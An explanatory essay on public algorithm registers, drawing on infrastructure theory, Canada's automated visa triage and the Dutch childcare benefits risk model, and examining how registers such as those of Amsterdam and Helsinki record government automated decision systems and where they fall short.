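# Keeping track of automated decisions after AI becomes invisible infrastructure

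## How working systems drop out of sight, and the lists meant to record them

An algorithm register is a public list in which a government body describes the software it uses to score, sort or decide people's cases. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened two of the first in 2020, and other cities and national governments followed. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 report for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, that counted 69 active public repositories of algorithms worldwide. Without such a list, someone who wants to know which systems were used in a case may have nowhere to look, because software that works smoothly inside an office attracts little attention.

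### One refusal letter

On 8 November 2024, an officer of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused a visitor visa to an Iranian citizen who wanted to see a common-law spouse and their children in Vancouver. The applicant went to court, and in a 2026 ruling the Federal Court treated the refusal letter and the officer's notes together as the decision. The court called the decision brief but did not find it unreasonable.

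Several pieces of software may have handled that file before the officer refused it. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, reports that the department began using statistical models in 2018 to triage online visitor visa applications from China and India, and added a model for all other countries in January 2022. The models sort incoming files and approve the eligibility part of some straightforward ones. Other systems distribute files among officers, pick out applications that may need more verification, or write short "annotations" that save the officer a search. The officer may also have read the file through Chinook, a Microsoft Excel-based tool that makes a client's data easier to read. The third triage model covers online applications from Iran in 2024, so it probably sorted this one, but an outsider would have trouble establishing anything more.

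The department says none of its automated systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. Since July 2025 it has sent an officer's decision note with most refusals of temporary resident applications, and since May 2026 with most refusals of permanent resident applications, though it may remove sensitive portions, according to the Government of Canada's *Explaining application refusals*. The notes may reveal less about the software than about the officers' reasons. In *Canada: IRCC adds officer decision notes to visa refusals*, a news item republished by BUILA, an association of British universities' international offices, the Canadian immigration lawyer Will Tao complained that the first notes repeated the old boilerplate and left out the use of Chinook, the triage and the timestamps. He was speaking days after the notes were introduced, and practice may have changed since.

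An automated decision is a decision about a person or case that software makes, or that software shapes by scoring, ranking or routing the case before an official decides. This definition is deliberately wide, so it includes a triage model even where an officer writes every refusal. Decision support is software output that an official should weigh before deciding, such as an annotation at the top of a file. Karas and Asadi (2026) classify Chinook as decision support in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. Automated decisions and decision support can overlap. For example, a risk score that sends a file to a slower queue has shaped the case, and it is also decision support if the officer then reads it. A register here means a public list of the automated systems that a government body uses. American federal agencies officially call theirs "inventories".

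### When is an infrastructure?

Well before governments had triage models, sociologists were asking why people stop noticing the systems they depend on. The standard reference, Star and Ruhleder's *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), is about the Worm Community System, custom software for biologists who study the tiny nematode *C. elegans*. It linked a genetic map, drawings of the animal's structure, research notes, a directory of scientists and the field's newsletter in one library. The community had about 1,400 scientists in some 120 laboratories. Star and Ruhleder, who belonged to the project as ethnographers, visited 25 of the laboratories over three years and interviewed or observed more than 100 biologists. Most respondents said they liked the system, but most had not signed on to it.

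The reasons were mundane. *Steps Towards an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1994), an earlier conference version, quotes a biologist whose laboratory ran the system on a machine that belonged to the plant genome people upstairs, and who could use it only in the evenings and at weekends. Another described a colleague who had spent three months getting something to print under UNIX, the operating system the software needed. Users found the screens easy, but they were held back by the lack of the right workstation, a network link, or a friend who was the systems administrator, all of which the designers took for granted.

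In the 1994 version of their paper, Star and Ruhleder called infrastructure "always a relation, never a thing". They use the word for whatever a group relies on without attending to it while working, so the same object can be infrastructure for one person and not for another. A cook treats the water system as part of making dinner, a plumber repairing it treats it as the job, and a city planner treats it as one variable in a complicated equation. For a blind person without a Braille terminal, the internet does not support communication at all. Star and Ruhleder therefore ask *when* something is an infrastructure, rather than what an infrastructure is. Their answer is that a large-scale technology becomes infrastructure for particular people when it fits their local practice so well that they can use it without stopping to think.

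They listed eight dimensions that mark this condition. Most have a recognisable counterpart in Canadian visa processing, judging by IRCC's own account, Karas and Asadi's review of the court cases, and *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). *Is This Not Enough?* compares what applicants write on Reddit with the department's impact assessment of its visa triage, a documented review of what the system could do to people's rights, safety or privacy.

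| Dimension | Meaning in the 1996 paper | Counterpart in Canadian visa processing |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | It sits inside other structures, social arrangements and technologies | Chinook displays records from the department's case management system |
| Transparency | Nobody has to reinvent or reassemble it for each task | The triage models sort files as they come in |
| Reach or scope | It extends beyond one event or one site | Three models cover visitor visa applications from the whole world |
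| Learned as part of membership | Insiders take it for granted and outsiders have to study it | Officers receive training on the tools; applicants trade theories on Reddit |
| Links with conventions of practice | It shapes a group's habits, and the habits shape it | Standard phrases recur in officers' notes |
| Embodiment of standards | It plugs into other tools in a standardised way | The tools run on information that the department already collects |
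| Built on an installed base | It inherits the strengths and limits of what came before | Chinook depends on Excel and on the older case system |
| Becomes visible upon breakdown | People notice it when it fails | Lawsuits over refusals brought Chinook into published rulings |

The word "transparency" in the list can be confusing. Star and Ruhleder call a tool transparent when people using it notice only their task, whereas in government policy transparency means disclosure. These meanings can conflict, because the people who run a triage model may stop noticing it so completely that no one thinks to disclose it.

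Star and Ruhleder adopted a remedy from Geoffrey Bowker, who named it infrastructural inversion in 1994. The researcher studies the background system and temporarily pays less attention to the people in the foreground. Their example is JoAnne Yates's history of American industry, in which the file folder is central to changes in how managers kept control. In a visa office, a researcher would study the queue by asking who wrote the sorting rule, which data it uses, and what changed for applicants when the department updated the Chinese and Indian models in 2022.

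Bowker and Star later applied the same analysis to classification schemes. A category records some differences and ignores others, and whatever fits no category tends to go unrecorded, along with the trouble it causes. In their study of the American inventory, Das and colleagues extend this point to AI, arguing that classifications never sort every case cleanly and that some systems end up at the edges. The Canadian impact assessment is an example. It is a questionnaire of mostly closed questions, and the weighted answers add up to an impact level between I and IV. The study of visa triage by Das and colleagues found that delay had real consequences for applicants, whose plans, jobs and families depended on an answer, and that the assessment did not adequately capture those consequences.

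### Invisible to whom?

Larkin (2013), in *The Politics and Poetics of Infrastructure*, a survey of the anthropological literature, disputes the idea that infrastructure is invisible until it breaks, calling it a "partial truth" and, as a description of infrastructure in general, "flatly untenable". Larkin lists a 2008 work of Larkin's own among those that repeat the idea. Governments often build infrastructure to be seen. When Indonesia launched its Palapa satellite, President Suharto pressed a button set among the jewels of a ceremonial dagger. Residents of one Mumbai slum call their two water pipes after the political parties whose politicians supplied them, and they know the pipes' diameters. Larkin treats invisibility as one end of a range, with grand spectacle at the other.

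The 1996 paper answered part of Larkin's objection seventeen years before he made it. It describes the image of a substrate that people build and maintain and that then sinks into the background, and rejects this image as "neither useful nor accurate". But Larkin was quoting a 1999 essay by Star alone, which does make the sweeping claim he objects to, and even the 1996 list keeps breakdown as its eighth dimension and refers there to infrastructure as "normally invisible". Still, the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Larkin, following the anthropologist Ashley Carse, holds that all visibility is situated, so that one person's background is another's daily concern, and the 1996 paper illustrates the same point with a plumber.

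So anyone who calls an automated system "invisible" needs to specify who cannot see it. In the visa case, the department's analysts know the triage models well, while applicants can look up that triage exists but cannot see its logic. In 2023 IRCC launched the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which learns risk patterns from confirmed cases of misuse so that the department can pick out new applications for further verification. Surprisingly, the department does not share the tool's outputs directly with the officers who decide individual applications. Its stated concern, a sensible one, is that officers might refuse someone simply because software had flagged the file. But this also means that the officer who writes a refusal cannot directly see a system that was used earlier on the caseload.

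People with technical skills can also lose sight of the systems they use. In *Machine Learning practices and infrastructures*, Berman (2023) analysed 21,555 questions that programmers had posted on the Stack Exchange forums about machine learning and notebook software such as Jupyter. Berman concluded that the notebooks had become infrastructure for these practitioners, who therefore risked losing sight of matters such as where their training data came from. The evidence is indirect, since Berman read forum questions and did not watch anyone at work, but it gives some reason not to assume that someone in an organisation must know these details.

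Larkin's argument also applies to registers, since governments build them to be seen. Larkin gives the example of housing for Aboriginal Australians with pipes that weren't connected to a sewer. The pipes still allowed officials to write reports and close budgets. A government can likewise keep a register mainly to show that it has one. Whether a particular register is like that depends on what its entries contain and who has managed to use them.

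### Four routes out of sight

The theory explains why people stop noticing software that works, but not how automated decisions in particular go unnoticed. This can happen in several ways, and the quality of the evidence varies among them.

Some AI comes in with ordinary office purchases. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities, five of which could not build AI themselves. Staff put cheap subscriptions on a government purchasing card, used free services or accepted donated tools, and in some cities the IT department found out afterwards, if at all. Vendors also added AI to products under contracts cities had already signed, and some refused to let a city opt out. Several employees described struggling to disable AI features buried in enterprise software their city needed, and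 one city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker.

Commercial off-the-shelf AI, meaning AI that an agency buys as, or as part of, a standard product not built for it, is awkward to register because there may have been no project and no moment when anyone decided to adopt it. The American federal government has its agencies report such AI in bulk. The interviews establish that AI does arrive without such a decision, at least in a small sample that leaned towards large cities. They do not show an unrequested feature going on to score or sort a resident's case, and the examples are mostly productivity tools. An assistant that summarises meetings could plausibly also summarise a claimant's file, and so influence the decision, but this is an inference.

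Reuse is a second way that systems drop out of sight. Johnson and colleagues describe "piggyback" contracts, in which a government adopts another government's existing contract with a vendor, often without negotiating new terms. Questions that a new tender would have raised do not come up. The same product can also appear in several places within a single government. When Das and colleagues tried to match inventory entries from year to year, they found that two bureaus of the US Justice Department had each reported a use titled "Thomson Reuters CLEAR". Canada's reused chatbot CANChat poses a similar counting problem. The worry is that each office sees only its own modest use and nobody examines what the shared component does across all of them, so a fault would appear as scattered odd cases in separate offices. This concern follows from Star and Ruhleder's dimension of reach, but neither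 Johnson and colleagues nor Das and colleagues tested it.

Sorting before a person decides is much better documented, because governments describe it themselves. In *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, IRCC explained that its system identifies simple applications for faster handling, such as those from certain people whom Canada had approved to visit in the previous ten years, and passes the others to officers according to complexity. It said that officers always make the final decision. Researchers mostly accept that statement but dispute what people conclude from it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's federal register, observes that public-sector algorithms often redistribute discretion among frontline staff, technical systems and the hierarchy without eliminating it. Some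 of the judgement moves to whoever designs the sorting system. The Dutch tax authority also ran its risk model on childcare benefit claims before an official decided on them.

Sorting applications could affect decisions even when the software never refuses anyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 applications would fail on eligibility and that a model automatically clears 400 of the sound ones. Officers receive the remaining 600, so the share of files that will fail rises from 30% to 50%. An officer who reads those files every day might come to expect problems and judge borderline files more harshly. IRCC seems aware of this risk, since it trains officers not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse, but it gives no figures on how well the training works. The evidence establishes that the software sorts applications and that applicants don't know its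 logic, but not how large any effect on outcomes is.

According to Karas and Asadi, Canada's Federal Court has declined to treat the use of software as a fault in itself. In *Haghshenas* (2023), it held that whether a decision is reasonable does not depend on whether AI was used. In *Raja* (2023), it ruled against an applicant who had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer miss anything. Applicants have won where the reasons themselves were poor. In *Safarian* (2023), for example, the court overturned a refusal for illogical reasoning in a case where the notes were largely boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook. A challenger who wants to blame the tool must therefore connect it to a specific error. This rule is fair in general but hard to meet if the tool's output is missing from the file. In *Mehrara* (2024), the court did not need the Chinook material to decide the case,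 but it cautioned that systematically deleting what processing technology generates may not be best practice.

The remaining route concerns rule engines, and the evidence for it is thin. A rule engine is software that applies written rules step by step, with no statistics or learning. It can easily seem to be just the statute in another notation, with nothing to register. Avola, which Dutch municipalities use, is one example. The closest thing to documentation of this route is IRCC's note, in which the department distinguishes "routine automation", which follows rules that humans set up, from "intelligent automation", which uses AI to learn and decide. The department denies using intelligent automation, but in the same note it counts predictive analytics for triage among its AI technologies and corrects the press for describing Chinook as AI. Each statement may be accurate on its own terms,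 but together they show how much can depend on how a tool is classified. However, the department also says it carries out impact assessments for every automated system that supports officers' decisions, whether or not the system uses AI.

There is reason to doubt that a rule engine is "just the law", because someone may have to settle questions that the law leaves open. Imagine a statute that grants a benefit to people whose income "in the month" is below a limit. Somebody has to tell the software whether wages that arrive on 1 April for work done in March are March income or April income. If the statute does not cover this, that person's choice settles every such case, whereas human clerks might have disagreed with one another and so exposed the gap. Any estimate of how often officials mistake such choices for the law itself would be a guess.

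### How to judge a register

Few lists of these systems exist. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, cite an OECD survey of 36 countries in which 35 reported using AI in at least one area of government. Three had a mandatory repository of uses, and ten more had one with optional contributions. Das and Guha also warn against treating any register as a complete list. Its contents depend on who must report, what the form has room for, and whether anyone fills it in.

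Measuring those conditions requires a few terms. A register is made up of entries, each of which records one system or one use of a system. Each entry has fields, which are the questions that officials answer about every system, such as what its purpose is or how to appeal. The scope rule determines which bodies and which systems must be in the register. Coverage is the share of systems in use that have an entry. Completion is the share of required fields that officials have filled in.

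A hypothetical city uses 40 automated systems. Its rule on which systems must be listed covers 25 of them, perhaps because it is limited to machine learning or exempts the police. Officials have listed 15. The form has 20 required fields, and the average entry fills in 12.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of all systems in use | 15 ÷ 40 | 37.5% |
| Coverage of systems within the scope rule | 15 ÷ 25 | 60% |
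| Completion | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% |
| Highest coverage that the scope rule permits | 25 ÷ 40 | 62.5% |

The city could truthfully announce that its register is 60% complete, but a listener would not know whether that meant 15 of the 25 required systems are listed or 12 of the 20 answers are filled in for each listed system. Nor would the listener know that only 37.5% of the city's 40 systems are listed. Ten systems are missing because officials did not comply, and a reminder or a penalty might bring them in. Another 15 are missing because the rule never required them, so even full compliance would raise coverage only to 62.5%. A complete register of all 40 systems would contain 800 answers, and the public has 180, or 22.5%.

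Das and Guha separate two reasons why a reader might fail to find an answer: structural omissions, where the register has no field for the information, and reporting omissions, where officials left an existing field blank. Completion measures only reporting omissions, so it is easy to inflate. Suppose that the eight blanks in the example include five fields that nobody ever answers, among them the one about appeals. If the city deletes those five fields, completion rises from 60% to 80% (12 out of 15) without giving the public any new information. Counting fields has the opposite bias, since it favors a long form even when most of it is empty. Labeling a field "required" doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) points to a European register standard that lets officials answer every field in free text and can't enforce the "required" label because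 taking part is voluntary.

The 40 is the weak point in the arithmetic, because a real city seldom knows how many automated systems it has, and each of the four routes removes systems from the count an auditor would need. The best available check is usually a second list from another source, such as purchasing records or a researcher's catalogue. Any system on the second list but not in the register is a proven gap. The comparison cannot show how many systems both lists have missed. Das and Guha, who tried something similar between countries' registers and international databases, caution that they had no complete ground truth to measure against. Coverage also depends on whether the register counts products or uses, since the Justice Department's two CLEAR entries are one product but two uses.

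Two further tests of a list are hard to express as a percentage, and the first is whether it is kept up to date. An entry written in 2021 about Canada's visa triage would have described models for China and India only, and would have been wrong by February 2022. Readers can follow such changes if the publisher dates its revisions, keeps old versions and gives each system a permanent identifier. The American inventory has had no such identifiers, so Das and colleagues had to match entries across years by title and description and check the doubtful pairs by hand.

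Registers can also be judged by who consults them and whether those readers can do anything with what they find. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports how ombudsmen and civil society organisations, who are among the most motivated and well-informed outside readers, responded to the Dutch register's entry on Avola. The entry raised more questions for them than it answered, and the paper concludes that the published information was too abstract to be meaningful to outsiders. Most consultation about what the registers should contain had been with the general public. The paper recommends involving ombudsmen, journalists and independent researchers more, since they have the capacity to use the entries.

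## The Dutch childcare benefits risk model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to choose which childcare and rent benefit claims its staff should check by hand. The authority also falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and many of them could not repay what it demanded. The affair became public in 2018 and led to the fall of the Dutch cabinet in 2021, according to Amnesty International's critical account of the model, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The software behind the affair came to light late, and mostly because particular people went looking for it, although Star and Ruhleder's list implies that a breakdown on this scale should have exposed it.

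### How the model picked claims

Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for registered childcare. The Benefits Agency, which was then part of the tax authority, pays it in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends, so a parent who claimed too much can end up with a large debt. The agency said it used the model to catch errors before they led to such debts.

The fullest official description of the model is in a letter to parliament dated 26 November 2021 from the state secretary for finance, the junior minister responsible for benefits (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Each month the agency's payment system drew up a draft decision for every claimant. Before paying, the agency loaded the drafts into the model, along with extra data such as the number of people registered at the claimant's address. The model scored each claim between 0 and 1 for the risk that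 it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for that month.

The exact cut-off is less clear. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model, and its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, gives two versions. An employee said the 100 highest scores went to staff, while the agency said it in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then the next highest.

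Staff built the model in 2013 from claims that colleagues had already checked and found correct or incorrect. The software identified features that separated the two groups and gave each feature a threshold and a weight. For example, if claims had more often been incorrect when the childcare was far from home, the model might add to the score of anyone who lived more than 10 kilometres away. Other indicators for childcare claims included the type of care, income, existing benefit debts, whether the claimant had a partner, and the number of children. A small "own contribution", the part of the bill that parents pay themselves, often weighed heavily. The agency kept retraining the model on newly checked claims. Some of these were drawn at random, but many had been selected by the model itself.

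One indicator recorded whether the claimant had Dutch nationality, alone or alongside another. A "no" raised the score. According to the state secretary, the agency included the indicator because a gang had brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names, and because staff had found more errors in claims from people without Dutch nationality. As the training data came to include more correct claims from non-Dutch parents, the indicator lost its predictive value. The agency dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

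The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The benefits agency needs to know a foreign parent's nationality, because entitlement depends on lawful residence. But the yes/no indicator treated a German registered with a Dutch municipality the same as someone with no right to be in the country. An indicator that combined nationality with registration or a residence permit would have been more informative about entitlement and less intrusive. The regulator could establish the violation only from March 2016, because the agency had not documented earlier training runs.

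In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million: €1 million for the indicator, €1 million for using nationality to look for organised fraud, and €750,000 for keeping Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file without needing them. The minister had accepted the findings.

Amnesty International calls the use of the model racial profiling. The regulator had considered racial discrimination but found too little evidence that the agency intended to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that effect. An analysis by the agency in late 2019 complicates the official account. Among the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year, people without Dutch nationality were over-represented, as were single parents, city dwellers and families with incomes under €20,000. The childcare model had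 stopped using nationality as an indicator the year before, so other indicators were presumably acting as proxies for it. The state secretary thought demography explained part of the pattern, since low earners receive the largest benefits, but could not rule out bias.

### What a high score set off

A high score put the draft decision on hold while an official checked the claim, but did not in itself stop anyone's benefit. New claimants sometimes waited months for their first payment, and existing claimants kept the old amount without the increase they had asked for. The official did not know the score or why the claim had been selected. They compared the claim with the legal conditions and asked for documents if something looked wrong. When parents did not send the documents, or the agency did not file them properly, the agency could wrongly cut the benefit.

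Hiding a score from officials can protect claimants from prejudice, as Canada's immigration department intends with one of its tools. In the Dutch case, it also meant that the official handling a file could not tell the parent what had prompted the check. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer. The agency later designed a new selection method in which officials know why they have received a claim and tell the claimant. It did so for a 2021 pilot on 500 rent benefit claims.

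### Who learned of it, and when

The first complaint is hard to date, although the rest of the sequence is better documented. The National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, concluded in 2017 that the agency had been disproportionately harsh with parents, so parents must have been complaining by then.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2013 | The agency starts using the model |
| 2013 | The deputy ombudsman questions the nationality indicator |
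| April 2017 | The data protection authority receives a tip about the agency's use of nationality |
| July 2017 | The tax authority denies holding second nationalities or selecting on them |
| 2018 | The scandal becomes public |
| April 2019 | The agency's director tells the regulator that the 2017 answer was incorrect or incomplete |
| November 2019 | The agency stops using the model |
| July 2020 | Members of parliament receive a briefing on risk models, the regulator publishes its report, and the agency formally shuts the model down |
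| December 2020 | A parliamentary inquiry publishes *Unprecedented Injustice* |
| October 2021 | Amnesty International publishes its report, and a member of parliament demands the model |
| November 2021 | The state secretary releases a description and more than seventy documents, and the regulator fines the minister |

Before they covered the model, RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw reported that the regulator was examining possible ethnic profiling of parents with a second nationality, a report relayed by the Dutch IT magazine Computable. Their later articles on the model referred to figures on the 1,000 highest scores, which the government had already released under freedom of information law between November 2020 and January 2021.

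From the agency's point of view, the model kept working. It produced a selection every month, and the agency stopped using it only because it needed the staff for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. The formal shutdown followed because the agency had not adequately described the privacy risks. Its management approved the missing assessment in March 2021, eight months after the shutdown. Households experienced the failure when a payment stopped or a repayment demand arrived. Parents almost certainly noticed the benefits system then, but the official who had handled their file could not have told them about the model's score because the official had never seen it.

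The model itself came to light through a tip-off, a regulator with the power to demand files, freedom of information requests and persistent questions from members of parliament. Star and Ruhleder's claim therefore holds here in a weaker form. A breakdown shows people the part of a system that affects them, but someone with legal powers may have to uncover the rest. Even then, knowing about the system may not be enough to fix it. The deputy ombudsman knew about the indicator in its first year and, after hearing the agency's explanation, replied that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The indicator stayed in the childcare model for five more years.

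### How much of the harm came from the model

Much of the damage had other causes. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. It also describes harsh rules, ignored warnings, and pressure on the tax authority to recover enough money to pay for its own fraud detection.

In a second letter, dated 8 December 2021, the state secretary explained that until October 2019 the agency had applied the law so strictly that parents who failed to pay a small part of their share of the childcare bill could lose the whole benefit. In a hypothetical case, if a family received €9,000 in benefits and paid only €900 of its €1,000 share, the agency could demand all €9,000 back. Families could ask for a payment plan suited to their means, but the agency refused one to anyone it had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. It often applied that label with little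 justification, or too quickly once a debt passed a certain amount.

Staff ran the group fraud investigations with database queries, not the model. From 2013 a joint team in the tax authority looked for people who organised benefit fraud, often through childcare providers, and the agency could then check the parents who used a suspect provider. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that in January 2014 staff requested data on every Ghanaian national who had claimed childcare benefit since the start of 2013, and that in their own summary they noted no link between nationality and misuse. The agency also kept a watch list. Staff added people to it by hand, and every new claim or change from those people then went to a manual check, often for years.

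The model still contributed to the harm. The state secretary conceded that people with high scores had a greater chance of a large correction, because being checked exposed them to the strict rules. Neither letter gives the number of wronged families the model had selected, so its share of the harm cannot be determined from them. Most likely, the law determined how severe the harm was and the model influenced who suffered it. The law also affected the model, because the training examples came from checks under those same rules, and a trivial omission could presumably count as an incorrect claim.

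### What a register entry could have changed

Parents would probably have gained little if the agency had published an entry in 2013, because an entry describes a system, and a parent holding a repayment demand needed to know what had happened in their own file. Neither the parent nor the official would have known whether the model had selected the claim. *Unprecedented Injustice* and Amnesty's report describe people who already knew that something was badly wrong. As *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* observes, people may not need technical or legal knowledge to recognise an injustice, but they often need it to make their case.

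The regulator could have gained more from a register. In July 2017 it received a wrong answer about nationality, which the agency's director corrected 21 months later. A public list of indicators that included "Dutch citizenship yes/no" would have given the regulator grounds to challenge that answer at once. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament would also have known what to ask for. But the register would have needed a field for the actual indicators, and the same organisation that misinformed the regulator would have had to fill it in honestly. Revealing the pattern among the 1,000 highest scores would have required a separate field on outcomes, because that pattern continued after the nationality indicator was removed.

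The regulator held that the model did not make automated decisions as European data protection law defines them, because an official checked each selected claim, so a register limited to fully automated decisions would have omitted it. A register limited to machine learning would have included the model but not the nationality queries or the watch list.

A register might have changed the agency itself most. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* cites earlier research in which registers had a "disciplinary effect", prompting organisations to take stock of their systems and risks. The state secretary admitted that the agency had evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield but had not reflected enough on its purpose or overall output. It is uncertain whether filling in a form would have made the agency do so, since it also ran the model for years without an adequate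 privacy assessment.

### What the agency publishes now

Amnesty International called for a public registry with detailed information on every algorithmic decision-making system in the public sector. The Dutch House of Representatives also called for a national register, according to the government's article *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (Digital Government, 2026). The article presents the resulting register as a way to regain public trust.

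In May 2023 the agency, now called Dienst Toeslagen, issued *Kader met waarborgen voor selectie-instrumenten* (2023), a framework of safeguards for selection tools, which it had not given up. Its *Visie op algoritmische systemen*, a policy statement written after the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, makes random samples the foundation of the agency's supervision. The statement also commits the agency to extensive publication in the register and bans complex self-learning systems as a basis for decisions with legal effects. Its definition of an "impactful" system includes software that helps to determine how the agency categorises or treats people, which would cover a model like the old risk model.

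The published entries explain how benefits are calculated in much more detail than how claims are selected for checks. Algorithm Register's *Calculate childcare allowance*, last changed in March 2025, gives the purpose, the legal basis and the data used to calculate the benefit. Its only mention of selection, in the machine-translated English version, is the phrase "selected supervision by an official", listed as one reason for a manual review. The page links to the agency's entries for three other benefit calculations and to Algorithm Register's *Population-based child scheme*, which describes software that finds children entitled to support under the scheme set up after the scandal. None of these describes a system for choosing which claims to check. If the agency now chooses them at random, there may be no scoring model to register, but parents could not learn this from the childcare entry.

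## City registers in Amsterdam, Helsinki and elsewhere in the Netherlands

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched their algorithm registers together on 28 September 2020, at a European conference on internet policy. The cities presented the registers as the first of their kind in the City of Helsinki's launch announcement, *Helsinki and Amsterdam first cities in the world to launch open AI register*. Amsterdam had been describing some of its own software online for more than a year when the Dutch public first got a full official description of the childcare benefits model, in November 2021.

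Amsterdam and Helsinki launched their registers in 2020. Wray (2020), in *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*, reported the launch as news on 29 September. Some accounts, such as Digital Government's article on Amsterdam's part in the national register, put the start in 2019, probably because the two cities agreed in November of that year to promote more humane and democratic uses of the internet. The registers grew out of that agreement, according to *Public AI Registers* (Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio, 2020), a white paper from the month of the launch.

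Helsinki began with five entries, for chatbots and a system that manages library stock. Amsterdam began with three, for software that checks parked cars, software that reads residents' complaints about public space and passes them to the right department, and a model that estimates how likely it is that someone is illegally letting a home to tourists. The holiday rental model automated a decision much as the childcare model did, since it helped the city choose whom to investigate.

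The two cities had more than thirty AI projects under way at the time, so the eight entries covered at most about a quarter of them. Part of the gap was deliberate. The cities said they had listed the services that were "ready and in use", and many projects were still experiments. According to VentureBeat's *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch algorithm registries to bring transparency to public deployments of AI*, an Amsterdam official promised that the register would later include all the city's algorithms. The cities had different rules for what to include from the start. According to *Transparency for smart cities*, a news item on the launch, Amsterdam included software that uses data analysis, statistics or self-learning to make predictions or decisions or give advice. Helsinki also included simpler programs that residents might think of as AI.

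### What an entry contains

Haataja and colleagues put together a template for entries from the literature on AI ethics and from discussions with experts.

| Section | What officials should explain |
|---|---|
| Overview | The goal, the uses, the people affected and roughly how the system works |
| Accountability | The responsible department, a contact person and any outside suppliers |
| Datasets | The data that the system learns from and works on, and their origin |
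| Data processing | The structure of the model and how well it performs |
| Non-discrimination | How the city tests for unfair bias, and whether affected people helped with the design |
| Human oversight | How staff can intervene, and what training they need |
| Risks | Known risks, the measures against them, the trade-offs and any impact assessments |
| Explainability | For systems with large effects on individuals, the reasons for a particular outcome |

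A city that answered everything on this demanding list would leave few structural omissions. Haataja and colleagues do allow a city to give the reasons for individual outcomes outside the register, which is sensible because a city cannot discuss one family's file on a public page.

The library system's entry in City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki*, the register's main page, is an example of an overview. The city library owns about 1.8 million items and used to keep a separate collection for each branch. It then moved to one shared collection and, in May 2019, introduced the Intelligent Material Management System to run it. Most of the stock now "floats", so a novel borrowed from one branch and returned to another can stay there. Radio tags let the system locate each item. Librarians set the rules, including how full the shelves should be, and surplus books go to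 a closed store called the "material hotel", from which customers can still reserve them. A Danish company, Lyngsoe Systems, built the software, which processes no personal data about borrowers.

A resident can learn from this what the system is for, who supplied it and roughly how it works. The overview also includes a checkable aim, that new material should reach branches evenly so that small libraries are not at a disadvantage, but it has no figures on whether this happens. The account is clear, though few people would have worried about this software, and the rest of Helsinki's register is similar. The register now has nine entries, eight for chatbots and one for the library system, and the city has marked one of the chatbots as no longer in use. None of the nine overviews describes software that scores, ranks or decides a resident's case.

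Helsinki's register has grown slowly. Wray (2023), in *Helsinki commits to explainable AI and human oversight*, counted eight listings in December 2023, only three more than at the launch. City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* nevertheless describes the register as a window on all the AI systems the city currently uses. It would be surprising if the register covered them all, given how easily AI arrives inside ordinary office software.

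Amsterdam merged its own register into the national register on 1 January 2025, partly to save on management costs. Digital Government reports that the national register contains more than 1,300 algorithms from over 500 organisations. Neither Digital Government nor the register's general listing gives a separate count for Amsterdam.

The national Algorithm Register, in a version from when it held 922 entries, lists Amsterdam's holiday rental model as "Out of use", so a homeowner whom the city investigated years ago could at least find out that the model existed. The impact assessment field in that entry reads "Field not filled in". The field is also blank for two other Amsterdam systems, a platform that matches jobseekers with work and a project that uses object recognition to protect weak bridges and quay walls. These reporting omissions do not show whether Amsterdam carried out the assessments.

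### The argument over the first registers

The white paper argued that registers would serve both the public and the government's own staff. Residents, journalists and researchers should be able to see how algorithms affect people's lives and object to those algorithms. Haataja and colleagues wrote that many government algorithms had no documentation of this kind, or had it only within the development team. Filling in an entry would make a team write down its decisions, its assumptions and the risks it saw. Cities might also have to renegotiate contracts with suppliers who wanted to keep details secret, and they could consult each other's registers when looking for a supplier.

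The three authors had a stake in the idea. Haataja ran Saidot, the Finnish company whose platform both registers used, and the other two worked for Amsterdam and Helsinki. Even so, they wrote that a register does not by itself solve the problems of harmful algorithms, incomplete data or biased developers, and presented it as a foundation for dealing with those problems.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi became an early outside supporter of the registers with *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020). He liked that the entries were dull, because parking checks and complaint forms showed AI to be ordinary digital technology, comparable in some ways to a utility such as water or gas. He thought cities could govern it with rules and practices they already had. He also argued that it does not matter whether anyone reads a register, because knowing that somebody *may* be watching is enough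 to improve what officials do in the first place.

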